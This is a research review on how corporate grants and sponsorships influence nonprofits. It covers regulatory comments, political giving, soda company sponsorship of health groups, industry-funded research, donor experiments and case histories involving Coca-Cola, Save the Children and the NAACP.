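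An example from Bertrand and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing and credit for poorer families and minorities. The next year both organizations objected to a draft rule on risky mortgages, partly because it would encourage large down payments. The researchers allege no deception, and a group that helps poorer families buy homes had its own reason to object.

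### Attention from regulators

When an agency issues a final rule, it also publishes a discussion of the comments it received. Bertrand and colleagues measured how closely this discussion resembled each company's comment. The resemblance was 16 per cent of a standard deviation greater for companies that had recently funded a nonprofit that also commented than for other companies that commented on the same rule. At agencies that usually name commenters, the discussion cited companies with such a nonprofit about 33 per cent more often. Across all agencies, the effect on citations was much smaller, and some estimates were indistinguishable from chance.

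These are measures of attention, and an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. The researchers didn't compare comments with the legal text of the rules, because a one-word amendment looks nothing like a comment. A company may also recruit allies and work harder on its own comments when it cares more about a rule. Bertrand and colleagues tested part of this explanation by controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency. The results hardly changed, but the researchers had no record of meetings and phone calls.

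### Comments for sale or comments made possible

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, "comments for sale", recipients change what they tell regulators in return for money. In the second, "comments facilitation", a company pays costs that might have kept a nonprofit that already agrees with it from commenting. Facilitation combines a selection effect with sponsor influence, because the nonprofit already held its opinion but needed the money to comment.

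The rise in shared commenting fits either explanation. It was stronger for rules that attracted many comments and in industries that a few companies dominate. Both patterns suggest that companies give strategically, since a contentious rule is worth more effort and a dominant company keeps more of the benefit, but they don't show what recipients do in return.

Comments from the same company and nonprofit resembled each other more after a grant than at other times, which favours the comments-for-sale explanation over facilitation. Bertrand and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared only companies in the same industry, nonprofits of the same type and comments to the same agency. Facilitation could explain this only if companies noticed when a nonprofit happened to agree with them unusually closely and gave to it just before it commented.

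This is fairly plausible. Large companies employ specialists who follow agencies every day, and nonprofits with expertise in an agency's work were more likely to receive grants when the company was commenting to that agency. In the working-paper version of *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) accepted that nonprofits' views may change over time and that gifts may coincide with those changes.

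Internal company documents give examples of careful selection. In a leaked budget for 1994, staff of the oil company Mobil's foundation recommended $15,000 for the Bermuda Biological Station, noting that one researcher's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and could influence legislation in Mobil's favour. Other grants look more like payment for a changed position, such as one from Coca-Cola's foundation to a dental association that then softened its language about soft drinks. These examples don't show how often either practice occurs. The statistical evidence that grants affect who comments is stronger than the evidence that they affect what commenters say.

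### How a hidden tie can mislead a regulator

Grants can distort a regulator's view even if every nonprofit says what it believes. Suppose five nonprofits support a draft rule and five oppose it. Commenting takes time and expertise, so each nonprofit has only a 20 per cent chance of filing a comment. On average the regulator receives one comment on each side and correctly infers that opinion is divided.

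Now suppose a company that dislikes the rule gives money to the five opponents, which raises their chance of commenting to 80 per cent. The regulator can expect four comments against the rule and one in favour. If officials think all five comments are independent, they will infer that nonprofits mostly oppose the rule. An official who knew about the grants could correct the error by dividing the four comments by 80 per cent and the one by 20 per cent, which gives five nonprofits on each side.

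Bertrand and colleagues make the same argument with a formal model, in which the harm comes from a subsidy that only one side receives. The grants they studied are public in principle, but the tax forms don't give recipients' registration numbers, so the researchers had to match names, cities and states by computer. An official reading hundreds of comments could hardly do the same. Some companies see an advantage in keeping their distance from the advocates they fund. In a leaked email about funding advocates for the weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote of "keeping Monsanto in the background".

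A subsidised comment may still improve a rule if it contains a sound argument that the agency would otherwise have missed. The danger arises when officials treat the number of commenters, or their apparent independence, as evidence in itself.

### Grants in politicians' districts

Companies may also choose charities to please a politician, regardless of what the charities say. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman who sat on the House Financial Services Committee. Walmart was then fighting card companies over fees. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such gifts form a pattern.

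To measure how much a legislator mattered to a company, the researchers counted the issues that the company lobbied on and the legislator's committees handled. The count changes when legislators move between committees or companies take up new issues, so the researchers could again compare each pair with itself over time. Corporate foundations gave more to charities in a legislator's district when the legislator mattered more to the company. Giving to a district also fell when its legislator left office, and later recovered. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation grant as a comparable one without.

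The researchers estimate that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be political. They reached this figure by comparing grants with contributions from political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns. When the number of shared issues rose by 10 per cent, campaign contributions rose by roughly 6.4 per cent and charitable grants by 0.4 per cent. If campaign contributions are entirely political, and the political part of charity responds at the same rate, then:

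political share of charity = 0.040 / 0.637 = 6.3 per cent

This share of all corporate giving in 2014 comes to about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what the committees gave to candidates in a year. The figure depends heavily on the second assumption. If a committee seat raises the value of campaign money by twice as much as it raises the value of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6 per cent. The dollar total also depends on the assumption that all corporate giving resembles giving by the foundations of very large companies.

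The study is about funders' motives. A food bank in the right district may never learn why it received a grant and may do nothing differently, while a better food bank elsewhere may have lost one.

### Soda companies and health organisations

Some studies count corporate ties without measuring what recipients did. *Sponsorship of National Health Organizations by Two Major Soda Companies* (Aaron and Siegel, 2017) identified 94 American health organisations that took money from Coca-Cola between 2011 and 2015, and 13 that took money from PepsiCo. Twelve took money from both, according to Boston University's *Probing Soda Company Sponsorship of Health Groups*, for a total of 95. Aaron and Siegel first listed 96, but later acknowledged that they had wrongly included the American Medical Association, the public health blog The Pump Handle reported.

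The gap between the two companies probably reflects how much each disclosed more than how much each gave, because a company that discloses its gifts will appear to have more ties than one that hides them. Coca-Cola began publishing a list of recipients after critics rebuked it for covertly sponsoring an obesity research group, and PepsiCo published no such list.

Aaron and Siegel also examined lobbying by the two companies, which had opposed 29 bills intended to reduce soda consumption or improve nutrition and had taken the side against public health measures in 97 per cent of cases, according to a summary by Corporations and Health Watch (2016). This is good evidence that the sponsors' interests conflicted with the recipients' missions, but the study did not test whether sponsorship affected the recipients' public positions.

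The researchers did point to Save the Children, which withdrew its support for soda taxes in 2010, a year after the two companies gave it more than $5 million. The charity said it had chosen to focus on early childhood education and that corporate support had nothing to do with the decision, according to BeverageDaily's *Big soda sponsoring US health organizations is a conflict of interest* (2016).

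### Foundations that follow their companies

Sponsor influence should be easiest to find where a recipient depends almost entirely on one company. *The swaying power of business* (Xu et al., 2026, *Journal of Management*) examined 214 Chinese foundations set up by listed companies. In about three-quarters of the yearly records, the founding company supplied more than 90 per cent of the foundation's income.

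The researchers sorted 16,765 projects into 15 causes, such as health, education and the environment. They measured how far each foundation's spending shifted from one year to the next as one minus the cosine similarity of the two years' spending shares. A foundation that repeats its allocation scores 0, while one that spends everything on education one year and splits its money equally between education and health the next scores 0.29. They measured changes in the company's sales across industries in the same way.

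When companies changed their business, their foundations tended to change causes. An increase of one standard deviation in business change was associated with a 21.6 per cent increase in the average shift in giving. Foundations often moved towards causes related to the growing business, giving more to health care as their companies' pharmaceutical sales grew, and more to environmental protection as sales in mining, chemicals and fossil fuels grew.

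The link was weaker in foundations whose executives had worked for nonprofits, and in those that received more money from donors other than companies. This fits resource dependence theory. But foundations with outside donors also tended to have executives from nonprofits. When Xu et al. included both factors together, the effect of outside donors was only marginally significant. Both factors protected work related to the foundation's stated mission more than other work.

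These results describe an extreme form of dependence. Company executives often sit on such foundations' boards and may tell staff to change causes, which a donor to an independent steward can't do. Foundations may also have hired nonprofit executives because they already valued continuity, so the hiring may not have caused the stability.

### Industry-funded research

In medicine, researchers can compare the findings themselves, because many trials test similar treatments and most disclose their funding. In 2012, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 such comparisons. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as independent ones to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports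 that they were also less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that a treatment was beneficial. A 2017 update covered 75 comparisons of more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The 2012 review found no greater risk of bias in industry-funded trials by standard checks, so poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. One possible explanation was that the trials' conclusions went further than their data. Companies may also fund trials of treatments that already look promising, which would be a selection effect, or choose a weak treatment for comparison, which would tilt the result without any false data.

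Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found a link between industry funding and positive results and six did not. The amount of industry involvement may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

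Nobody has assembled comparable evidence for research on technology companies. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue from examples and from the history of other industries that similar influence is well under way. Their most useful idea is "industrial selection". A company can fund researchers whose methods tend to produce answers it likes, without interfering in their work. Those researchers publish more and win promotion, so their methods spread through the field.

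They also argue that researchers can change their standard of proof depending on the result. Meta researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent in a study of benefits to well-being. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. A gap that large had a 1.5 per cent probability of arising by chance, but the team treated it as insignificant after correcting for the number of tests. The contrast is troubling, but such corrections are normal when researchers test many outcomes, and different teams ran the studies.

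Disclosure may also be patchy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people on Meta's list of funded researchers and fellows, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Because one person may write several papers or none on the funded work, these counts are a reason to investigate but don't show how often researchers conceal funding.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted funding acknowledgements and citations for about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. For 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

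Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers more than the average paper did, which the study describes as insular. But publicly funded and unfunded papers each favoured their own category even more strongly. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, compared with 5.03 for unfunded papers. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, so funding type accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The study gives the figure as 13.3 per cent because it did not square the correlation.

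Gnewuch and Ruas show that companies pay for work that attracts attention, which may give them some influence over what the field studies. They did not test whether funded papers reached conclusions that suited the funder. Citation patterns are not evidence of altered findings, because researchers may cite an industry-funded paper for introducing a tool they use, such as Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch.

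### What the records leave out

A phone call asking a nonprofit to drop a subject leaves no trace in tax returns or public comments, and anticipatory compliance, where the nonprofit avoids the subject without being asked, is even harder to detect. In their working paper, Bertrand and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this "hush money". If companies mainly bought silence, grants should increase shared commenting least on the subjects that a nonprofit usually comments on, but the link was strongest on those subjects. The researchers call this only suggestive, because nobody can count the comments that nonprofits decided not to write.

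Most corporate support for community platforms also falls outside these data. *Hall of Mirrors* covers American charities that received foundation grants and commented on federal rules. It excludes memberships, data contracts, in-kind gifts, direct corporate donations and stewards registered abroad. A steward's decision to accept AI-generated text or change how a leaderboard ranks products will rarely appear in a comment to a federal agency.

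Many open-source projects keep dated public records of proposals, code reviews and votes. Researchers could use them to compare a project with itself before and after a gift, and to check whether gifts made after a decision also predict it. The records would not include any proposal that a manager, with a funder in mind, chose not to post.

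## Experiments and surveys on how donors, members and staff react

People may become less willing to support a nonprofit once they learn that a company funds it, whether or not the money has changed any decision. This reaction is easier to test than a sponsor's influence on decisions, because researchers can randomly choose who sees the sponsor's name and compare the groups. But most participants in such experiments have no history with the nonprofit, so evidence about members and staff has to come from surveys and interviews.

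### Sponsors and the value of a small gift

Psychological research suggests two opposite effects a sponsor's logo could have on donors. People who are unsure what to do often copy others (social proof), so the logo might attract donors. People also tend to make less effort on shared tasks (social loafing). In an early demonstration, students pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. A donor who sees five rich companies on a charity's list of sponsors might likewise conclude that another $20 will hardly matter.

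Bennett, Kim and Loken (2013), in *Corporate sponsorships may hurt nonprofits*, tested these competing predictions in five studies. In the first, 54 students read an appeal from a real charity for homeless young people, and some of them also saw the logos of Target, General Mills, 3M, Starbucks and US Bank. All the students then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to give money, volunteer and ask friends to help. Those who saw the logos averaged 3.69, compared with 4.41 for the others, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Students who saw the logos also liked the companies more (5.90 against 5.33).

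The later studies changed the participants, the request and the kind of donor on display.

| Study | Participants | Measure | With company sponsors | Without sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 students | Willingness to help, 1 to 7 | 3.69 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 102 adults online | Willingness to sign a petition, 1 to 7 | 5.04 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 83 students | Willingness to help, 1 to 7 | 3.38 | 3.93 |
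| 4 | 82 students | Quarters donated, out of 12 | 8.24 | 11.00 |
| 5, ordinary condition | 90 students across both conditions | Willingness to donate, 1 to 7 | 3.06 | 3.60 |
| 5, after imagining a corporate job | As above | Willingness to donate, 1 to 7 | 3.93 | 3.29 |

The petition in the second study asked the government to give the charity more money, so participants would not have had to give any themselves. Sponsors still made them less willing to sign. In the third study, some students saw about 70 names of students and staff at their own university instead of company logos, and their willingness rose to 4.62. Social proof therefore seems to work when the other donors resemble the reader. Bennett and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect because the list of names was much longer than the list of companies.

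The fourth study is the most persuasive because it involved real money. The researchers paid each student twelve quarters, showed them an appeal for a local children's hospital, and let them donate any number of the coins in an envelope that hid the amount from other students. Those who saw the names of the charity's actual corporate sponsors gave $2.06 on average, a quarter less than the $2.75 the others gave. However, giving away pay from an experiment is easier than giving away one's own savings.

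Students who saw the sponsors believed less strongly that their gift would make a difference (3.96 against 4.68). They rated the charity's integrity about the same as the other students did and thought it no better funded. Bennett and colleagues concluded that people gave less because their own gift seemed less important, rather than because they distrusted the charity. In their statistical model, this feeling accounts for 0.88 of the 2.76-quarter gap in giving, or about a third, so much of the effect remains unexplained. They measured integrity with a single question, and a study of 82 people could easily miss a small loss of trust.

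If they are right, some donors may give less to a steward after a corporate gift because they think the company has taken over the job of supporting it, so the steward should not assume that they suspect influence. Bennett and colleagues mention a college in Idaho that dropped the name Albertson in 2007, hoping to win back alumni who, because of the Albertson Foundation's support, weren't giving.

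In the fifth study, half the students first wrote a paragraph imagining themselves as a manager at a major corporation. Sponsors did not reduce these students' willingness to donate. Their average willingness was higher with sponsors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the other students, sponsors reduced willingness to donate, but the drop was only marginally significant, as it was in the third study. On a community platform, developers who work for a sponsor might react like the students who imagined a corporate job, and hobbyists like the other students.

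Telling donors that the nonprofit still needs money may not offset the effect of sponsors. In a small follow-up with 34 people, the appeal showed that the charity had raised only $50,000 of its $100,000 goal, yet sponsors still lowered willingness to help from 4.20 to 3.31. Bennett and colleagues suggest explaining what a small gift achieves, how much of the budget the company covers and whether the company gave cash or services, but they did not test these remedies.

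### Whether partners reduce trust

Another pair of experiments found some evidence of lost trust. In *Judge a nonprofit by the partners it keeps*, Dong (2020) described a fictional charity against childhood obesity to 154 Americans recruited online. Some read that it worked with two companies, others that it worked with eight, and a control group read nothing about partners. Participants then rated ten statements about the charity's honesty, goodwill and competence. Trust averaged 5.44 out of 7 with no partners, 4.87 with two and 5.13 with eight. The gap between no partners and two was about 0.7 standard deviations, while the gap between two and eight was small enough to be chance.

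Dong's second experiment, with 173 people, found no loss of trust. Average trust was 5.10 with no partners, 5.12 with two and 5.22 with ten. The partners differed from those in the first experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. This time Dong used named organisations, including other nonprofits and state health departments, and just 23 participants saw a list made up only of companies. The second experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react to corporate partners alone.

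Dong also asked how likely people were to donate, volunteer or recommend the charity. On average, the groups that saw partners scored 0.37 points lower than the control group in the first experiment and 0.20 points lower in the second. These gaps are roughly a quarter and an eighth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the 0.6 standard deviations in Bennett and colleagues' first study. Both could be due to chance. Small studies reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, so published figures from studies of 50 to 100 people may exaggerate the typical loss of support.

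The number of partners made no clear difference in either experiment. But even Dong's long lists were short by the standards of large charities. In *A Nonprofit Perspective on Business–Nonprofit Partnerships*, Shumate, Hsieh and O'Connor found 2,418 business partnerships on the websites of 122 of the largest and best-known American nonprofits, an average of about 20 each.

The mix of partners mattered mainly to people who already distrusted charities. In Dong's first experiment, each extra point on a seven-point scale of cynicism about nonprofits was associated with 0.19 points less trust when all the companies were retailers, but 0.06 points more trust when they came from different industries. Dong had predicted the opposite and, after seeing the result, suggested that cynics may suspect a charity of depending on one industry. In the second experiment, however, cynics were more distrustful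 when a charity combined different kinds of partner, such as a company and a government department. A steward therefore can't conclude that more varied funders will reassure its critics.

### The reason for a partnership and the identity of the partner

People can see the same corporate payment to a nonprofit as help for a cause or as an attempt to buy a good reputation. Wang and Shumate's *The Effect of Corporate–Nonprofit Partnerships on Intention to Donate and Volunteer* reports two experiments, with 966 and 970 participants, on how such judgements affect support. The first gave participants explanations of why a company and a nonprofit worked together. The second varied the type of partnership, how long it had lasted and who announced it.

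In both experiments, people who thought better of the partnership were more willing to support the nonprofit. The explanations affected willingness to volunteer by changing what people thought of the partnership. The type of partnership also mattered, but its duration and the source of the announcement did not. Wang and Shumate's subtitle, "It's the Why Not the What", slightly overstates these findings because the type of partnership is part of the "what".

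The researchers could randomly assign explanations but not opinions, so part of the link between approval and support may exist because people who already want to volunteer judge the partnership more kindly. The result still gives stewards a reason to explain a deal when they announce it, though an explanation that improves people's opinion of the deal doesn't show that the deal is harmless.

*Understanding how corporate social responsibility partnership factors influence nonprofit supportive intentions*, by Harrison, Vafeiadis and colleagues, reports an online experiment that varied the nonprofit's reputation, the length of the partnership and its fit, meaning how well the company suits the cause. Fit had no direct effect, but short partnerships with a good fit did better on every outcome. This need not contradict Wang and Shumate, since duration could matter for well-matched partners and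 still show no effect on average.

Contributors to a community platform could see both a good fit and a conflict of interest in the same corporate funding deal. For example, a company that trains AI models on text is an obvious match for a website full of text, and its business gives it a practical reason to pay. But that business also gives it an interest in the site's rules on copying and AI-generated content.

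A funder's fame can also affect people's willingness to donate to the nonprofit it funds. In *Reputation spillover effects from grant-providing institutions*, Willems, Waldner and Vogel (2019) gave citizens different information about a nonprofit's funding from a foundation or a government department, and asked how willing they were to donate to it. Receiving a grant made no difference in itself. Awareness of the foundation affected willingness to donate, but the researchers found no such effect for a prominent government department.

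Willems and colleagues cite earlier studies in which foundation or government grants drove private donors away, and others in which grants attracted them, particularly donors who knew little about the nonprofit. Such donors may treat a grant as a sign that an expert has checked the organisation. Regular users of a website need that assurance less because they can judge the site for themselves. None of these studies tested funding from a controversial company, whose fame could put people off.

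A nonprofit's reputation can also pass to the company. In Bower and Grau's experiment, respondents read a charity's logo on an advertisement as an endorsement. Grau warned that a company could use a licensing deal to get an apparent seal of approval from a nonprofit that doesn't grant any. The result also suggests that a written ban on logo uses that imply endorsement, such as the American Cancer Society's, is weak protection.

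### Members and staff

Working with companies may lead a nonprofit's members and staff to question whether it is still the organisation they joined. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Herlin, 2015) examined this in a Finnish social welfare organisation, using 257 survey responses and seven interviews. The results suggest that such work can threaten a nonprofit's legitimacy by challenging its core values and its members' sense of what it is.

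Herlin judged the risk greatest in integrative partnerships, the closest kind on Austin's continuum, because the company usually has more power. Herlin thought short projects under the nonprofit's control were safer, and advised choosing companies with similar values. Brand licensing was risky even though it requires little joint work, because it gives someone else control over the nonprofit's name. This fits what Bower and Grau found among consumers.

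The study covers one organisation in one country, and Herlin drew up five propositions from existing theory before comparing them with the data. It therefore shows how a partnership can threaten legitimacy better than it shows how often this happens. Harrison and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the advice about short projects, because short partnerships also did well in it if the fit was good. However, its participants were judging a nonprofit as potential supporters and had not spent years working for it.

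Dong points out that the worries in Herlin's study came from managers and employees who identified strongly with their organisation. Someone who has never heard of a charity may take a corporate partner as evidence that it is competent. If so, the same announcement could attract new donors and upset existing members, and a survey of the general public would miss the members' reaction.

Kandel, Baluch and Piening (2024), in *Mate or menace?*, interviewed nonprofit members to find out when they see a partnership as a threat to identity. This depended on members' judgements of whether the partnership fitted what they expected of their organisation (congruence) and how much it meant for the organisation's identity (relevance).

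A gift's relevance to a project's work matters, as well as its size. Suppose a cloud company donates server space to an encyclopaedia written by volunteers. Some editors may dislike the company, but few would think that the choice of servers defines an encyclopaedia. Now suppose an AI company pays the encyclopaedia's steward to test machine-written articles. The sum might be smaller, but the deal concerns who writes the encyclopaedia, and editors who joined a human project could see it as a threat. A steward that reviews only gifts above a certain amount would review the server donation but might overlook the AI deal.

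*Red Lines and Green Lights*, published in May 2026, also examines conflict over identity. It lists mission drift and doubts about "who we are as an organization" among the challenges of working with businesses. Its focus is identity work, the effort people put into forming, defending or revising their idea of what their organisation is. From this perspective, an argument over a sponsor can be part of how members settle what they stand for, and does not necessarily mean the partnership has failed.

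*Partnerships between nonprofit organizations and businesses*, a thesis based on telephone interviews with American nonprofit managers, suggests that some sought out companies to recover moral legitimacy with the public. In doing so, they could lose cognitive legitimacy with their clients, who might no longer take the organisation's purpose for granted. The interviews were with managers, so they can't establish how clients reacted.

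### What managers expect from a first partnership

Nonprofit managers who have never worked with a company seem fairly unworried about the danger of doing so. In *Relation, Exploitation, or Function?*, Basil, Runté and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,071 nonprofits in the United States, Canada and France about partnerships that a company would publicly promote. They left out nonprofits with earlier partnerships because people tend to revise their memories to fit what happened later.

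Managers tended to agree that a partnership would be respectful, fair and helpful to both sides, with averages from 4.74 in France to 5.08 in the United States on a scale of 1 to 7. They tended to disagree that the company would exploit them, with averages between 2.98 and 3.26. Their ratings of practical benefits, such as stable resources, new skills and greater efficiency, averaged between 3.65 and 3.81, just below the scale's midpoint of 4.

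Practical benefits nevertheless had the strongest link with managers' plans. Basil and colleagues estimated how a manager's intention to enter a partnership changed with each expectation while the other two stayed the same:

| One-point rise in the expectation of | Change in intention to enter a partnership |
|---|---|
| Practical benefits | +0.54 |
| A good relationship | +0.23 |
| Exploitation | −0.09 |

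Fear of exploitation had about a sixth as much weight as practical benefits. The three factors together accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in intentions. These are correlations, and a manager who already wants a partnership may overstate its benefits. Average intention to enter a partnership was between 2.8 and 3.2, below the midpoint of the scale.

The low concern about exploitation may reflect inexperience. Basil and colleagues cite earlier research in which the nonprofits with the least experience of marketing partnerships had the least realistic expectations of them. Most of the nonprofits surveyed were also tiny, and half of those that gave their size had at most one full-time employee. About 17 per cent of the American and Canadian organisations that the researchers contacted completed the survey, and managers with no interest in companies may have been less likely to reply.

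The two questions about exploitation were also narrow. They covered whether the company would exploit the nonprofit and whether it would use the partnership to "whitewash" its image, but not whether the nonprofit might change a decision in order to keep the money or whether its members might object. A manager who expects honest treatment from a company could still drop a policy that the company might dislike.

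Managers in the survey rated whether a partnership would give their organisation "legitimacy with the public", and their answers followed the same pattern as their answers about efficiency and stable resources. The staff and members in Herlin's and Kandel and colleagues' studies worried instead about a loss of identity or legitimacy. A steward's managers could therefore expect a deal to improve its standing while its contributors expect the opposite, and the managers may not learn of the disagreement until they announce the deal.

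### From donors to contributors

Contributors to a community platform give labour, so they may not respond like donors. A volunteer who writes code may feel less needed once a sponsor pays four developers, just as the students felt their quarters mattered less. But paid developers might review the volunteer's code sooner and make the work more rewarding. Bennett and colleagues' first study combined willingness to volunteer with willingness to give money. Wang and Shumate looked at volunteering separately but measured only intentions, and many people who say they would volunteer never do.

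Contributors also know the organisation well, and the evidence is mixed on what difference this makes. Bennett and colleagues speculated that people who care strongly about a cause may play down what companies contribute to it, which would protect their motivation. Herlin's study suggests that people with strong ties have more reason to fear for the organisation's identity. Both could be true of the same person, since a long-standing contributor may feel entitled to object because they are confident that their own work matters.

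The companies in these experiments were also unusually inoffensive. In their first study, Bennett and colleagues used well-known companies with a moderate fit to the charity. For the first experiment, Dong excluded industries that participants strongly liked or distrusted, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and described the partners only by industry. This was good practice because it separated the effect of having a partner from dislike of a particular company, but it also means the results probably understate the reaction to an AI company whose products compete with contributors or are trained on their work.

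Wang and O'Connor (2022), in *Can corporate–nonprofit partnerships buffer socially irresponsible corporations from stakeholder backlash?*, studied real companies and found that charitable partnerships did not shield them from backlash when they behaved irresponsibly. Combining good works with misconduct made people more willing to speak out against the company. The study measured anger at companies, not at their nonprofit partners, but a steward that displays a sponsor's logo could be drawn into the dispute.

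Researchers running experiments usually question people one at a time, whereas contributors can read each other's objections and organise in public, as Blender's users did over Anthropic's membership. Bennett and colleagues found that students became more willing to help after seeing 70 names from their own university, which suggests how much peers can matter. A public list of respected contributors who are leaving might have the opposite effect, though the study did not test that. Contributors to an open-source project can also do more than a dissatisfied donor, who can only withhold a gift. They can fork the project, and a successful fork could draw away developers, users and future donors.

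Averages can hide this danger, because a few people often do much of a platform's work. Suppose a platform has 1,000 contributors, of whom 20 do half the work in equal shares and the other 980 share the rest equally. If a sponsorship drives away five of the 20, the platform loses 12.5 per cent of its work, but a survey that counted every contributor equally would record a loss of half a per cent. If the sponsorship instead drives away 100 of the 980, the platform loses only about 5 per cent of its work, but the survey would record a loss of 10 per cent.

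## Case histories from health, environmental and policy nonprofits

Emails, court filings and dated policy statements sometimes show why a nonprofit changed its position, which grant records and experiments can't. They can also show that a familiar accusation is wrong, or that it rests only on two events happening in the same year.

### Coca-Cola and the children's dentists

In 2003 the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to the foundation of the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, the professional body for children's dentists. The academy had previously called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, as Bertrand and colleagues recount. Its president, David Curtis, defended the gift and told reporters that the evidence on soft drinks was "certainly not clear". Michael Jacobson, director of the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that campaigns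 on nutrition, wrote "What a difference a million dollars makes" in a comment reported in CSPI's *Corporate money co-opts nonprofit groups, says reports*.

Jacobson had expected the gift. In a letter that February, while the academy and Coca-Cola were still negotiating, CSPI (2003) warned the academy that members would resign in disgust and that Coca-Cola would get the use of the academy's good name for the price of one television commercial.

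In the *AAPD Leadership Perspective on the AAPD Foundation's Collaboration with the Coca-Cola Foundation*, leaders of the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry replied that the gift was unrestricted, involved no endorsement, and would pay for research by universities that the academy would choose by competition. Joel Berg, president of the academy's foundation, denied any change of policy and called the charge of influence "ludicrous", according to the news story *Be wary of big money, health groups are warned*.

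Berg's denial holds up fairly well. Curtis's full sentence was about the "exact role" of soft drinks, a narrower doubt than critics attributed to him. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry adopted a policy on vending machines in 2002, before the gift, and revised it in 2005, after the gift. The revised version still linked sweetened drinks to a higher risk of decay.

The leaders' tone is harder to defend. In the same document, they cited a study in which neither diet nor regular cola made dental plaque acidic enough to dissolve enamel. They also said that tooth decay had fallen over fifty years while people drank more soda, though they added that this did not mean the two were related. Dentists with no tie to Coca-Cola would have had less reason to bring up these points.

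### Save the Children and soda taxes

PepsiCo's foundation awarded Save the Children $5 million in early 2009 for work in India and Bangladesh, and the charity began campaigning for soda taxes only afterwards, according to a 2010 New York Times story republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Save the Children backs away from soda tax campaign*. Accounts of the charity's later retreat from the taxes often get this order wrong. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Were soda company donations to health groups a conflict of interest?*, for example, the charity supports the taxes, receives the money and then backs away.

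Coca-Cola's money is more suspicious, although Save the Children had received only about $400,000 of it since 1991. In 2010 the charity's executives were seeking a much larger grant from the company. That October, while the talks were still going on, the charity told activists that it would no longer support soda taxes. It had backed campaigns for them in Mississippi, New Mexico, Washington State, Philadelphia and the District of Columbia.

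Carolyn Miles, the charity's chief operating officer, accepted that the "constituents" who found soda taxes controversial included corporate donors, but said that neither the two companies' money nor fundraising had affected the decision. Both companies said they had asked for nothing.

Save the Children may have been drawn into campaigns for soda taxes without planning to be. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, had given it $3.5 million to combat childhood obesity, and some of the local groups that received this money used it to push for the taxes. The charity then paid for lobbyists and polling in Philadelphia and Washington and became publicly identified with the campaigns, and its executives took notice. A charity known for relief and education could reasonably decide to leave tax politics to other groups.

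Officials at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had encouraged the tax advocacy, so a funder had also helped shape the charity's original position. PepsiCo's grant can't have been a reward for abandoning that position, but the hope of another grant from PepsiCo, or a first large one from Coca-Cola, could have influenced the executives. Only records of their review could show whether it did.

### New York's limit on large sodas

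In 2012 New York City's Board of Health voted to stop restaurants, delis and street carts from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces (about half a litre). The soft-drink industry sued. The New York conference of the NAACP, America's oldest civil rights organisation, and the Hispanic Federation, a network of Latino service agencies, filed a joint brief supporting the industry.

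The NAACP and the Hispanic Federation both had ties to soda companies. Nonprofit Quarterly lists $266,000 in grants from Coca-Cola's foundation to the NAACP and its chapters in 2010 and 2011, including $200,000 for a health programme called Project HELP. CSPI traced at least $2.1 million from Coca-Cola to the national NAACP since 1986, according to Nutrition Insight (2013). The Hispanic Federation had also received money from soda companies, and its former president had recently taken a job at Coca-Cola.

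*In N.A.A.C.P., Industry Gets Ally Against Soda Ban* (Grynbaum, 2013) reported that Coca-Cola's longtime law firm, King & Spalding, had written the brief. The lawyers described Project HELP but did not say who had helped pay for it. The NAACP's New York office referred Grynbaum's questions to the soda industry's lobbying group, which referred them to Coca-Cola.

The leaders of both groups had published articles against the limit in July and August 2012, before the groups filed the brief and before Coca-Cola's latest $100,000 grant to the national NAACP, in December. The NAACP New York State Conference's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed in the later appeal, mentions these articles.

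Mayor Michael Bloomberg called the NAACP's stance an "outright disgrace". PepsiCo replied that it never asked community partners to take up policy issues on its behalf, according to The New York Times' *Minority Groups and Bottlers Team Up in Battles Over Soda* (2013). José Calderón, the Hispanic Federation's president, said the federation would probably have opposed even a limit that covered every business. This suggests that the federation sincerely disliked such laws, but it also means that the rule's unfairness to small shops, which the brief emphasised, was not its only objection.

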